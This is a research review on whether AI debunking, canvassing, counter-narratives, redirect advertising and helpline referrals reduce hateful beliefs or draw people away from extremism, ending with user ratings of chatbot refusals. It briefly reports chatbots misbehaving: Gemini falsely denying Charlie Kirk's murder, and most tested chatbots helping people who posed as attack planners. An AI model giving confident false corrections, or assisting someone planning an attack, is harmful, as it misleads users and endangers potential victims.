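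A conversation might be needed partly because people hold the same belief for different reasons. Among believers in the Great Replacement theory, which in this study meant that Jewish groups are deliberately changing the makeup of the American population, 60% of the supporting claims came from only one participant each, so a standard rebuttal would have missed most of them. This may also be why tailoring helped here but not in the experiment by Bär and colleagues, where the AI-written messages responded to a post and the user hadn't given any reasons to answer.

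### Believing less and disliking less

The conversation changed people's feelings about Jews much less. Average favourability rose only 0.95 points more in the debunking group than in the group that had an unrelated chat, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.2). One likely reason is that most participants didn't dislike Jews to begin with, or at least didn't say so. Only 266 of the 1,224 rated them below the midpoint of 50.

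Among those 266, favourability rose by 7.3 points more than after the unrelated chat and 6.1 points more than after the label. The researchers had planned to check whether initial favourability made a difference, so they didn't find this result by searching through subgroups. This is the best evidence so far that correcting a false claim can reduce hostility as well as belief in the claim. But the researchers describe the 7.3 points as a 25% increase, which implies a starting average of about 29, so most of these people presumably still saw Jews unfavourably afterwards.

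The most antisemitic participants were also harder to persuade. Debunking had less effect on belief among people in the top quarter for overall belief in the six claims, and among those who rated Jews least favourably. It is unclear whether the same is true of people who make openly antisemitic remarks during the conversation. The researchers report in the main text that such remarks made no significant difference, but explain in the supplement that they couldn't test this because nobody in the other two groups had discussed the subject.

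About a month later, 896 people answered the questions again. About half of each person's change in confidence during the experiment remained. The debunking group's confidence had risen only slightly, from 67 to 70, but the control group's had drifted down, so the gap had narrowed. The lasting effect on feelings is less certain. Among people who had initially seen Jews unfavourably, about half of each person's change remained, but the groups no longer differed significantly. The group comparison is better evidence of the conversation's effect, because the figure for individual change also counts people whose ratings moved for unrelated reasons.

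Two features of the study probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary use. Participants were paid volunteers, so they had a reason to stay and read what the chatbot wrote. Claude's only task was also to change their minds, whereas an assistant that mentions a fact while declining a request is attempting much less. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, published the study and has an interest in finding a remedy. However, the researchers registered their design and main predictions in advance, which left them little room to choose a convenient result.

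### Which part of the conversation works

The effect of a debunking conversation might come from its facts, its politeness, its length or the several chances it gives people to reply. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed one feature at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 people who believed various conspiracy theories talked to GPT-4. The table shows six of the experiment's eight versions. The other two changed only how the researchers measured belief, and made no detectable difference.

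| Version | What was different | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing: the AI answered the person's reasons with evidence | 10.9 |
| Informing | The AI's instructions were to inform rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| Short | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| Open | Participants knew beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Debate | Participants expected a debate with the AI | 11.9 |
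| No facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts differed reliably from the standard one. The experiment couldn't detect differences smaller than about six or seven points, so some of the other changes may matter a little. Still, an assistant doesn't seem to need to hide its disagreement or spend several paragraphs on small talk.

The 3.8 points in the last row are very close to the effect of the label in the antisemitism study. The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, since one is a fall over time and the other is a difference between groups. But they suggest that telling people a belief is wrong weakens it by a few points, whether in one line or a whole conversation, and that most of the remaining effect comes from evidence. This also makes it less likely that debunking beat the label just because it took longer.

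A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether changing people's beliefs requires a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full conversation, 11.8 after a single message and 1.4 after an unrelated chat. The researchers estimate that the single message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. This is encouraging for AI assistants, because someone who wants a hateful post may read one reply and leave. Even among paid participants, 5% quit during the full conversation, compared with fewer than 1% of those who got the single message.

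In the first experiment, even the short version of the AI's replies came to nearly 600 words over three messages, or about 200 words each, so it doesn't show that one sentence is enough. The single message also answered reasons that participants had already written down at the researchers' request. A requester who types "Immigrants commit nearly all the crime in this town. You know it's true, right?" has given no reasons, so an assistant would have to ask for them or guess which ones matter to him.

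Of the versions in these experiments, the one without facts also comes closest to testing empathy. Without evidence, the model used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, its first message asked the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims and first responders of the September 11 attacks. The researchers also compared the AI's opening messages across four of the versions. Belief fell further when these messages relied more on evidence and credible sources. Rapport, stories and appeals to empathy were not linked to larger falls, and one analysis associated appeals to empathy with slightly smaller falls. This comparison is only correlational, but it is consistent with the experimental result.

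It wasn't a fair test of empathy, however, because the researchers measured belief that the government planned the attacks. Evidence bears directly on a factual claim like that, but feeling sorry for a firefighter gives nobody a reason to doubt it. Experiments would need to measure hostility to show whether empathy reduces it.

### When the facts are not in yet

Rumours about who is to blame often spread within hours of an attack, when there is little evidence for an assistant to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking in these conditions in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They ran one experiment in the days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held a conspiracy belief about the shooting, and another after the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042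 believers. Participants either talked about their belief with a version of Google's Gemini, discussed cats and dogs with it, or read a list of fifteen facts about the event.

Compared with the chat about pets, debunking lowered belief by 7.0 points in the Trump experiment and 7.5 in the Kirk experiment. This is roughly half the effect in the antisemitism study, but still respectable given how little anyone knew. Debunking also lowered belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than the fact list did, which means the list itself lowered it by only about one point. By contrast, the single tailored message in *Just the Facts* lowered belief by about ten points more than an unrelated chat, although on different topics. Accurate facts seem to do little to change a person's belief unless they address that person's reasons for holding it.

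When the gunman's motives were unknown, as in the Trump case, Gemini's replies relied less on facts. They more often pointed out what nobody knew yet, asked what evidence would support the person's suspicion, or recommended reliable sources. If someone asks for a post blaming immigrants for an attack that morning, an assistant could similarly reply, "The police haven't named anyone. What have you seen that points to an immigrant?" But the researchers didn't assign these approaches at random, so we can't tell which helped.

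Debunking claims about recent events is risky because the model may be out of date. In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, Gemini's replies wrongly denied that he had been murdered. A confident false correction could damage a user's trust, especially if the user already suspects that the company behind the assistant is hiding something.

The effects on other outcomes were weak. Two months after the Trump experiment, people in the debunking group were less inclined to think that the truth about a second assassination attempt would stay hidden. Debunking theories about Kirk did not reduce conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church, but it lowered belief in other popular conspiracy theories by 3.3 points. That effect was barely significant, and was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned for the follow-up.

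The Kirk experiment also included questions about political violence, one of which was when it is acceptable to harass an ordinary opponent online so that they feel frightened. Debunking did not change the answers. Average support was already only about 12 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it had little room to fall. Even so, this is the only result in these experiments that deals with harassment, and it gives no reason to think that correcting a belief makes people less willing to harass.

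### Stories on the doorstep

The best evidence that conversation can reduce hostility comes from conversations between people. Kalla and Broockman (2019), in *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation*, worked with campaign groups whose canvassers knocked on voters' doors. In the first of their three experiments, the canvassers discussed immigrants living in the United States without authorisation. They asked voters for their views and listened without criticising even hostile remarks. They talked about immigrants they knew and asked voters about a time when someone had shown them compassion. They also corrected common misconceptions and argued for more welcoming policies.

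A second group of voters got the arguments and corrections but did not exchange stories. A third group had a brief chat about something else. All three groups later answered surveys that seemed unrelated to the visit.

The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 SD, averaged over surveys up to about four and a half months later. For example, people strongly supported 33% of the welcoming policies on average, compared with 29% in the control group. Conversations that used only arguments had no detectable effect (0.02 SD), and the difference between the two kinds of conversation was significant. The full version was also longer (11 minutes against 5), but length probably doesn't explain the result, because in the second experiment, about transgender people, a version lasting under eight minutes did as well as one lasting more than ten.

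The canvassing effect of 0.08 SD is much smaller than the 0.64 SD in the antisemitism study, but the canvassers were trying to change broad attitudes that were the subject of an election campaign, and their effect was still measurable after months. The 0.08 SD average also includes people who came to the door and then declined to talk. Among those who began the conversation, the estimated effect was 0.12 SD.

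An assistant has no personal stories to exchange, but it may be able to use someone else's. In the second experiment, some canvassers showed voters a video of a transgender woman describing how a restaurant manager had tried to make her use the men's toilets. These canvassers neither told their own stories nor asked for the voters', but their approach worked about as well as the version that included stories from both. A third experiment, by telephone, found a smaller effect of 0.04 SD.

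Kalla and Broockman (2023) later found, in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, that hearing about the experiences of someone from the other group was enough to reduce prejudice. Prompting people to recall a similar experience of their own had no detectable additional effect. In the Twitter experiment by Gennaro and colleagues, by contrast, an appeal to the reader's own experience did slightly better than a report of someone else's, though the differences were small and a one-line remark about a hurt friend is barely a story. An assistant could therefore relate a true, published account of what happened to somebody, and say where it comes from.

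The canvassers' refusal to judge is harder to imitate, because turning down a hateful request implies a judgement. Kalla and Broockman argue that condemnation makes people defend their views more stubbornly, but they didn't test a conversation that condemned anyone. Other evidence is less worrying, since the label in the antisemitism study did no harm on average, and teachers in the Finnish anti-bullying trial did about as well when they told bullies plainly that their behaviour was wrong. An assistant should probably still criticise the request rather than the person, if only because insulting the person achieves nothing.

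### Chatbots that stand in for other people

Some researchers have had AI stand in for the people whom participants dislike. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) gave Democrats a chatbot playing a typical Republican, and in some of their studies gave Republicans one playing a Democrat. Participants knew that it was an AI, and their task was to find out what the other side thought about the environment or immigration.

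Immediately after a ten-minute conversation, Democrats rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 for warmth, compared with 17 among those who had chatted about cats and dogs or played a video game. In another study, 67% of participants then chose to talk to a real member of the other party rather than do a deliberately unpleasant task, contemplating their own death for three minutes, up from 61% in the control group. In a further study, warmth rose by nearly ten points straight after a five-minute chat, but a week later the gain was only one point and not significant. Pooling two of the studies gave a small remaining effect of 0.12 SD.

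These conversations may have worked more by correcting people's beliefs than by increasing their empathy. Democrats had badly underestimated how much Republicans care about the environment, and those whose estimates improved most also warmed most to Republicans. When the researchers had another AI rate the transcripts, the chatbots that played opponents differed from the others mainly in contradicting stereotypes, and less in empathy and friendliness. Contact between real people, however, seems to work mostly by reducing anxiety and increasing empathy. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that people can take in an opponent's points more easily when nobody is there to judge them.

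Extending this to an assistant that pretends to be a Muslim or a Jew when someone makes a hateful request would be unwise. The chatbots in the study were more extreme than the partisans they represented. They did some good because participants' own ideas were even less accurate, but a caricature of a minority could easily confirm what a bigot thinks. Disliking the other party is also a milder problem than wanting to attack an ethnic group. An assistant can get much of the benefit honestly by reporting what members of the group say in surveys or interviews.

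In *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?*, Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst (2026) had white Americans talk with GPT-4o over five rounds. Three versions of the chatbot discussed Latin American immigrants. The first argued that everyone in the country shares an American identity, the second argued that immigrants can be both American and Latin American, and the third stressed the differences between the groups. A control version talked about technology.

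The two inclusive versions made people less likely to see immigrants as a separate group, by about 0.3 SD. But neither version significantly increased people's belief in the value of diversity, their willingness to donate or the number who signed up for emails from organisations that help immigrants. People who had heard about a shared identity were somewhat more willing to take actions such as signing a petition, but the test comparing all four groups was not significant.

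Even these results may be too favourable. The researchers excluded people who couldn't correctly say what the chatbot had talked about, which removed about a third of the shared-identity group but only 2% of the control group. They had already relaxed the rule for the shared-identity group because 65% of it failed the original check. People who ignore a message are probably the least affected by it, so dropping more of them from one group undoes part of the benefit of random assignment. More reassuringly, the chatbot that stressed differences didn't measurably increase division either.

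### Correction against empathy

In *Just the Facts*, which tested conversations with AI, facts worked and appeals to feeling did little, whereas canvassers' arguments failed until they added stories. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the teams measured. The AI experiments mostly measured whether people still believed a particular claim, while the canvassing experiments measured how people felt about a group and what policies they supported. People can learn that immigrants commit less crime than they thought and still not want them as neighbors.

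Canvassers also argued differently, working from talking points about common misconceptions. These are closer to the fact list in the Trump and Kirk experiments than to a reply that addresses one person's evidence. A canvasser can't be expected to have an answer to every claim a voter might make about immigration, but a language model can often give one. The failure of the canvassers' arguments is therefore weak evidence against tailored correction.

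The antisemitism study is the only one that used tailored facts and also measured dislike of a commonly hated group. It found an effect among those who disliked the group, which is some evidence that facts can change prejudice. But the effect was in one subgroup of one study, and the direct comparison a month later found no significant difference. The canvassers' effect was smaller, but it lasted for months and was replicated in further experiments.

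When a request rests on a false claim, an assistant should therefore correct the claim first. Several experiments have found that corrections have an effect on belief that is large by the standards of this research, and an assistant can supply facts without pretending to be something it isn't. Adding an empathy-based reply is reasonable, but nobody has shown that one from a chatbot reduces hostility for long. To test this fairly, researchers could recruit people who already dislike a group, give them tailored facts, a true account from a member of the group, or both, and ask them a month later how they feel about the group.

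The experiments suggest that an assistant can be open about the purpose of a correction and limit it to one message, which makes it easier for an uninterested person to ignore. This evidence doesn't settle whether an assistant should argue with people who didn't ask for its opinion, which depends partly on its developers' rules.

### When there is no claim to correct

The large effects in the debunking experiments don't apply to requests that contain no factual claim, such as the request for a comment that makes Maya feel ugly or a request for a list of slurs to shout at a football match.

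Sometimes a hateful request rests on a claim the user hasn't stated. Suppose a man asks for an insulting rhyme about the Roma family next door. If the assistant declines and asks what happened, he may say that they jumped the queue for council housing. The assistant can't know whether that is true, but it can explain how councils allocate homes and ask how he found out. Gemini was in roughly the same position after the Trump shooting, with few facts about the case but some useful questions to ask.

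If the user says he can't stand Roma people, the canvassing experiments are the best guide. The assistant could briefly tell him about a real Roma person who has described being chased out of a shop, and leave him to think about it. We should expect this to have little effect. Trained canvassers who spent ten minutes talking with ordinary voters at the door moved attitudes by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and those voters were probably less hostile than someone who has just asked for an insulting rhyme.

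These experiments are even harder to apply to hostility towards one particular person, because they all dealt with beliefs or attitudes to groups. A story about a stranger with eczema might make the pupil kinder to people with eczema, but he may dislike Maya for reasons unrelated to her skin. The assistant can still tell him in one sentence how she would feel on reading the comment. No dialogue experiment has tested whether that would change his mind.

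## Messages meant to draw people away from extremist movements

Some people who send hateful requests belong to an extremist movement or are thinking of joining one. Governments, charities and technology companies have tried for about a decade to reach such people online, mostly with advertisements, videos and private messages. An assistant could do some of the same things, such as keeping a hostile person talking or telling them where to find help. Most of the organisers counted clicks and replies, so we know much less about whether the people they reached changed.

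### Leaving a movement and giving up its beliefs

These programmes have three aims. Prevention means stopping people from joining a violent movement. Disengagement means that a member leaves or stops acting on its behalf, and deradicalisation means that he gives up its beliefs. The last two can happen separately. A man may stop going to meetings because he has a new baby but still believe everything he heard there, or he may lose faith in the cause but stay because all his friends are members.

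Suppose Erik, who joined a white supremacist group last year, asks an assistant for a leaflet to recruit students. He might lose most of his social life if he changed his mind, whereas a pupil who repeats a slur he heard at a football match would lose little by dropping it. Davey, Birdwell and Skellett (2018) explain in *Counter Conversations* that recruiters draw people from public pages into private chats, where they make real friends and feel important. If an assistant showed Erik that the crime figures in his leaflet were false, he might accept this and still go to the group's next meeting. The AI conversations that weakened antisemitic beliefs addressed only those beliefs, not the social ties that keep people in a group.

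Offline programmes therefore tend to combine mentoring with family counselling, mental health care or other practical support. Their results are also hard to judge. As Davey and colleagues point out, the British government reported that over 300 people had completed its Channel programme and become less vulnerable to extremism, but did not publish how it measured this.

### Advertisements beside extremist searches

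The Redirect Method is the best-known attempt to reach people who are looking for extremist material. Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, and the British company Moonshot first tried it in 2015 and 2016. By 2022 Moonshot had used it in more than 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *The Redirect Method* (2023). It works like ordinary online advertising:

1. Specialists list search terms that suggest an interest in joining a violent movement or consuming its propaganda.
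2. They collect existing videos that undermine the movement's claims, such as talks by former members or by religious figures who oppose violence.
3. They buy advertisements that appear when someone searches for one of the terms.
4. Anyone who clicks on an advertisement gets the videos. The ordinary search results stay where they were.

Choosing search terms takes care because researchers and extremists look for many of the same things. In a 2019 American campaign, a search for *The Turner Diaries*, a white supremacist novel, did not trigger an advertisement unless it included "PDF". The organisers, who describe this rule in the Washington Institute's *The Search for Extremism*, took the extra word as a sign that the person wanted to read the book. A student writing an essay might want the PDF too. An assistant has an advantage because it usually sees more than a few words and can ask what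 the material is for.

*Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* (Chicago Policy Review, 2019) summarises the RAND Corporation's evaluation of the early campaigns. People clicked on 3.2% of the advertisements aimed at jihadist searches and 2.2% of those aimed at far-right ones, compared with an average of 3.2% for online advertising. They watched the videos for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. RAND could not show that the videos changed anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

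The 2019 campaign didn't establish its effect on viewers either. Its advertisements appeared over 200,000 times and drew about 4,500 clicks, mostly from people searching for white supremacist material. Viewers watched roughly 6,000 minutes of video in total, or a little over a minute per click. The organisers admit that they don't know whether people were persuaded, briefly unsettled or "hate watching". Such figures measure only attention, although the Radicalisation Awareness Network maintains that they allow a rigorous evaluation of a campaign's impact. Some of the playlists had ambiguous titles, such as "The Truth About Jihad", so some clicks may have come from people who expected the opposite of what they got.

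The organisers thought the method had shown its promise after a mass shooting in El Paso, Texas, during the campaign. The advertisements related to white supremacism appeared 104% more often and received 59% more clicks, and people spent 224% more time watching one of the playlists. The organisers concluded that demand for opposing content had outgrown demand for extremist content. But on these figures, the share of people who clicked fell by about a fifth, even though more people were searching.

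The opposing videos also had to compete with other content on the page. YouTube adopted parts of the method in 2017. According to CBS News' *YouTube's efforts to combat extremist videos falling short, researchers say*, researchers from the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, searched the site for two days in spring 2018 and were three times as likely to find extremist videos as videos opposing them. When an assistant declines Erik's request, it doesn't show him a rival leaflet beside its answer, although he can look for one elsewhere.

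The organisers could easily design a better evaluation by showing the advertisements to a random half of the people who search for the chosen terms and comparing what both halves search for over the next few months. This would need the search company's cooperation and raise privacy questions, but without such a comparison nobody can tell whether the method works.

### Private messages to strangers

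The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London organisation that works against extremism, had people write privately to Facebook users who openly supported extremist causes. *One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) reports that ten former extremists sent 76 messages in the first trial. More than 60% of the recipients saw the message, and 59% of those reacted, which could mean replying, blocking the sender or changing their privacy settings.

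Casual and sentimental messages in this trial got replies more than 80% of the time, while messages in some other tones got none. Only 76 messages were spread over several tones, so each percentage is based on a handful of people. The trial was also too short to measure any lasting change in belief.

ISD then ran a larger programme with money from Facebook. The staff started with people who commented on public pages that attracted extremists. Software picked out those who used violent or dehumanising language, and specialists checked a sample of them by hand, looking at such things as profile pictures, friends and signs of involvement offline. The messages came from former extremists, survivors of extremist violence and professional counsellors. Davey and colleagues report how many people remained at each stage:

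| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Commented on the chosen pages | over 42,000 |
| Used violent or dehumanising language | about 7,000 |
| Sampled for checking by hand | 1,600 |
| Judged suitable for contact | 814 |
| Contacted | 569 |
| Replied | 112 |
| Exchanged at least five messages | 76 |
| Showed a sign of possible change | 8 |

A reply rate of one in five is impressive for messages from strangers, which often landed in a secondary inbox. But the eight people counted at the end are only 1.4% of those contacted. ISD uses a more favorable figure, one in ten of the sustained conversations. The standard for counting someone was also low, because a person could qualify by asking to continue the conversation by phone or in person, or by saying that it had challenged his views. Two in five of those who suggested they had changed their minds, at most three people, stopped posting extremist material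 on their own pages. They may have kept posting it privately, and there was no comparison group to show how many would have stopped anyway.

It is unclear which tone kept people talking. The report's summary recommends a casual or meditative tone for this purpose, but its main text finds no notable link between tone and sustained conversation. Casual and meditative openings drew the most first replies overall, while an argumentative tone seemed to do better with the far right. These comparisons are weak because the senders chose their own tones and used some much more than others.

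The most successful sender opened by showing an interest in what the other person had posted ("Could you tell me more about what you are sharing"), then gently disagreed. More forceful senders also got replies, but their conversations showed fewer signs of change. Vague small talk, for instance about Jane Austen, did badly. Conversations that mentioned extremism lasted longer, although this may partly be because a long conversation has more chances to reach the subject. All eight promising conversations dealt with extremism directly.

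Speed seemed to matter as well. The sender who answered most quickly kept more than 80% of conversations going, one of which lasted more than 500 exchanges. ISD didn't assign senders or response times at random, so this person's skill may explain the result instead. Still, an assistant answers within seconds at any hour, whereas ISD's volunteers had jobs and sometimes needed reminders.

ISD's senders had to explain the programme if anyone asked about it. All seven people who asked broke off contact or became aggressive, which suggests that openness could also backfire for an assistant. Openness didn't seem to harm the AI conversations about conspiracy theories, but their participants were paid volunteers, while ISD's recipients had just learned that a friendly stranger had selected them for treatment. People may resent the concealment more than the disagreement. If so, an assistant that is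 open about its view from the start would be less likely to provoke this reaction, but seven cases are too few to tell.

### Counter-narratives and the people most at risk

Counter-narratives against extremism challenge the story a movement uses to justify violence, such as the claim that Muslims must fight the West to defend their faith. Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020) reviewed 19 studies of such messages in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*. In the 11 randomised experiments they could pool, the messages reduced what the reviewers call risk factors for radicalisation by 0.38 standard deviations. The studies that compared people before and after a message, without a control group, showed no significant change.

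The 0.38 SD effect is weak evidence about extremists, because most participants were school or university students and the risk factors were largely ordinary prejudices, such as hostility to another nationality or the belief that Muslims are dangerous. Messages about people who defy a stereotype reduced these risk factors by 0.40 SD. This is useful for answering everyday hateful requests, but we can't infer from it how to answer Erik.

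Carthy and colleagues found few studies of violent intent, and the results were discouraging. The studies also used loose measures, including American participants' support for military action in Muslim countries. *Update on Campbell's Countering Violent Extremism programme*, a 2024 summary by the review's publisher, says the evidence on violence is not yet conclusive and could change with better research.

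*A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns* (Treacy, Reed and Glazzard, 2024) found 30 reports on 25 real campaigns and describes the evidence that such campaigns work as limited. Twenty-one of the campaigns were aimed at Islamist extremism and only two at the far right alone. The Council of Europe's *Study on the effectiveness, risks and potentials* (2025), which covers hate speech more broadly, also reports a lack of comparable data on what works.

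The main evidence that counter-narratives can do harm comes from an experiment by Bélanger and colleagues, which tested nine messages against Islamic State on American Muslims. On average, the messages slightly reduced support for the group (p = 0.043). But among readers of five of the nine messages, those with a higher "need for closure" (a wish for firm answers and a dislike of uncertainty) tended to support Islamic State more. This pattern did not appear in the control group. The researchers concluded that counter-narratives backfire among the people most at risk.

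This conclusion is too strong. The researchers identified the at-risk participants by their agreement with two statements, one about enjoying a structured life and the other about disliking unpredictable situations. These participants were not known to have any contact with extremists. Earlier studies had linked this trait to radical views, including among imprisoned members of terrorist groups, but many peaceful people have it too.

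The five results also aren't five separate confirmations, because the researchers compared each of the nine messages with the same control group of roughly 90 people. In that group, people with a high need for closure supported Islamic State somewhat less than others did, which is odd for people supposedly at risk and may be a fluke. If it was, it would have made several messages look harmful at once. The researchers don't report the direct test of a backfire, which is whether people with a high need for closure supported Islamic State significantly more after reading a message than similar people in the control group did.

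The answers are also suspicious. Average support for Islamic State was 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, on questions that included whether participants would consider joining. Half of the participants had a postgraduate degree, and support rose with education. They came from a commercial survey panel, and many probably clicked through without reading carefully.

The differences between the messages may still be informative. The five messages that seemed to backfire included all three religious ones, which quoted the Quran against killing, but none of the three political ones, which portrayed the group's leaders as liars who exploit lonely and insecure recruits. The political message worked best when it came from someone who had left Islamic State, lowering support by 0.79 points, or about half a standard deviation. If the pattern holds, an assistant would do better to explain how a movement treats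 its recruits than to lecture believers about their religion.

### Warning people in advance

Prevention can also start before people hear the propaganda. Psychologists call this inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine. They warn people that someone will try to persuade them, show them a weak version of the argument and help them answer it. The communication researcher Kurt Braddock has applied the idea to extremist propaganda. The hope is that the warning will redirect reactance, so that people resent the recruiter's attempt to manipulate them instead of the advice against him.

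Carthy and colleagues found only one eligible randomised study of inoculation. In that study, inoculation reduced risk factors by 0.57 SD, more than any other technique in the review, but the differences between techniques were not significant. One study, which did not measure violence, is too little evidence to rank inoculation above the other techniques.

Inoculation comes too late for Erik, who has already accepted the group's arguments and now wants to spread them. It suits a fifteen-year-old who asks, "Some guys from my game want me in their private server. They post jokes about Jews. Is it worth joining?" The assistant could answer, "Groups that are recruiting often start with jokes and friendly chat, then move to private channels. If they tell you that only they can be trusted, you could ask yourself why they don't want you to hear anyone else."

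The boy has asked for advice before committing himself, so he is much easier to help than somebody who wants a leaflet written. An assistant that mistook his question for a hateful request would miss a good chance to help him. The warning also doesn't have to come from a trusted messenger with a dramatic past, although we don't know whether it works as well from an AI assistant.

### Sending users to human help

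Technology companies have some experience directing people with extremist interests to human services. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* (Saltman, Kooti and Vockery, 2023) describes a search tool that Facebook developed with campaign groups. It points people who search for white supremacist or neo-Nazi terms to organisations that help members leave these movements. Windisch and colleagues say that redirecting searches has led some people to start talking to such organisations, including the American charity Life After Hate. These conversations are more meaningful than clicks, since the person has to write or speak to somebody, but they don't show how many people left.

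Some of these people may be readier to accept help with their own troubles than arguments about their politics. Moonshot found that people who searched for far-right topics were 48% more likely than a comparison group to click on advertisements for mental health services (reported in Euronews, 2018). This suggests that an offer of help needn't mention extremism. It doesn't mean that mental illness causes extremism, or that the people who clicked went on to see a counsellor.

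AI companies already make such referrals for other problems. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that maintains a list of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries. When an assistant's software detects signs of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, it can send the user to ThroughLine, which finds a nearby service with people available to answer.

In April 2026 ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, said the company wanted to do the same for violent extremism. According to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), the service would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services. The Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism set up after the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand, was in talks with ThroughLine about advising on the chatbot.

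The tool was in testing at the time and had no release date. The article's first version, on 2 April, opened by saying ChatGPT users who show violent extremist tendencies "will be" directed to it. A later version, which Free Malaysia Today published on 13 April as *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026), says only that they "could be". OpenAI confirmed that it works with ThroughLine but didn't say it would use the new tool.

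Other work on chatbots for this purpose is also at an early stage. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, has published early observations from a programme exploring whether chatbots could support violence prevention workers and help move users from online contact to offline help. Companies have deployed advertisements and search tools that lead to anti-extremist groups, and assistants that refer people in a personal crisis. But public evidence from 2026 suggests that an assistant that refers people because of their extremist views is still a proposal being tested.

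Such a referral also depends on the assistant recognising the problem, and adding a helpline number makes little sense if the same answer helps with an attack. In March 2026, ASIS International, an association of security professionals, described a test of ten popular chatbots in which researchers posed as people planning attacks and included clues such as racist remarks. Eight of the ten chatbots gave help in more than half of their responses.

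Taylor's main argument for referral is that ending the conversation may leave a person alone with the problem. He says people tell a chatbot things they would be too embarrassed to tell a human, so if it cuts them off, nobody else knows they need help. This is plausible, but Taylor has a financial interest in the argument because he sells referrals. Nobody has compared what extremist users do after a bare refusal with what they do after a ban or an offer of help.

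ThroughLine had not yet decided whether its tool might alert the authorities about dangerous users. People who suspect that a helpline reports to the police will probably not call it, but a service that never reports anything could miss someone about to kill. An assistant that offers a contact should at least say truthfully who will answer and what they may pass on.

### An answer to Erik

An assistant could reply to Erik, "I won't write a recruitment leaflet for the group, but I'm curious what drew you to it, if you want to talk about that. If you ever think about leaving, this organisation is run by people who have done it themselves." It would then give the contact details of a real service in his country. Much like ISD's most successful sender, the assistant would ask about the subject he cares about without insulting him.

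Offering a contact is the easiest part to copy, because it takes one sentence and Erik can ignore it. Assistants already do this for people in other kinds of trouble. It may also help someone who isn't ready yet. In ISD's first trial, one man told the sender he didn't need any help. The sender didn't press him, and a week later he wrote back to ask for it. This is a single anecdote, but it suggests leaving the offer open instead of pressing it. The contact has to work, though, because a number that nobody answers could confirm Erik's view that only the group cares about him.

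An assistant could also keep up a calm conversation, and its speed and patience might give it an advantage over ISD's senders. But the senders were human, and most of the people they contacted never replied. Unlike them, Erik started the conversation, but he may leave as soon as he learns that he won't get his leaflet.

Other parts of this work seem to need a human, especially the personal story of someone who left an extremist movement. One man in ISD's first trial refused to believe a sender who used a pseudonym because "you could be anyone". Another looked up his sender and remarked on the man's unusual life story, but an AI assistant has no life story to look up.

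The human doesn't have to be a former extremist, though. In ISD's larger programme, former extremists were the most likely to get a first reply, but survivors of attacks had the longest conversations and counsellors had the most conversations. Counsellors are also far easier to find. Unlike an assistant, all of these people can meet Erik in person, notice when he stops answering and help him find new friends. Davey and colleagues thought an online conversation alone was unlikely to get someone out of a movement, even if it was with a human.

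## How users judge different kinds of refusal

If a refusal annoys Erik, he may ask another model for his leaflet. People's opinion of a refusal could therefore affect what they do next, and several teams have asked people to rate refusals worded in different ways. Unlike most counterspeech research, these studies look directly at refusals by a machine, but they record only what people thought of the answer, not what they did afterwards.

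### Five answers to the same question

The most detailed study is by Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!* They recruited 480 people in the United States and used 20 questions that someone could ask for a good or a bad reason. One question asked for some classic jokes. With it came a motive to imagine, which was either to compile a light-hearted coffee-table book or to find jokes that could be twisted to offend particular groups. OpenAI's GPT-4o had written five answers to each question in advance:

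- a direct refusal without a reason
- a refusal with a reason
- redirection to related information
- partial compliance, which never mentioned declining
- full compliance

Each participant rated eight answers, which made 3,840 ratings in all. Four of the eight were full compliance, and the other four were one of each remaining kind. For half of the participants, the malicious motives met with full compliance and the harmless ones with the other four answers. For the rest it was the other way round. The paper's regression gives these averages, on scales from 1 to 7:

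| Answer | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Zheng and colleagues report that partial compliance cut negative reactions by more than half compared with direct refusal. This figure compares increases over full compliance. Direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points, and partial compliance raised it by 1.11. The total frustration score was about a third lower for partial compliance than for direct refusal.

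People also preferred full compliance when their assigned motive was malicious. The terms of the paper's more detailed regression add up to satisfaction scores of about 5.4 for full compliance, 4.1 for partial compliance and 2.4 for a direct refusal. People even rated full compliance the most ethically appropriate answer.

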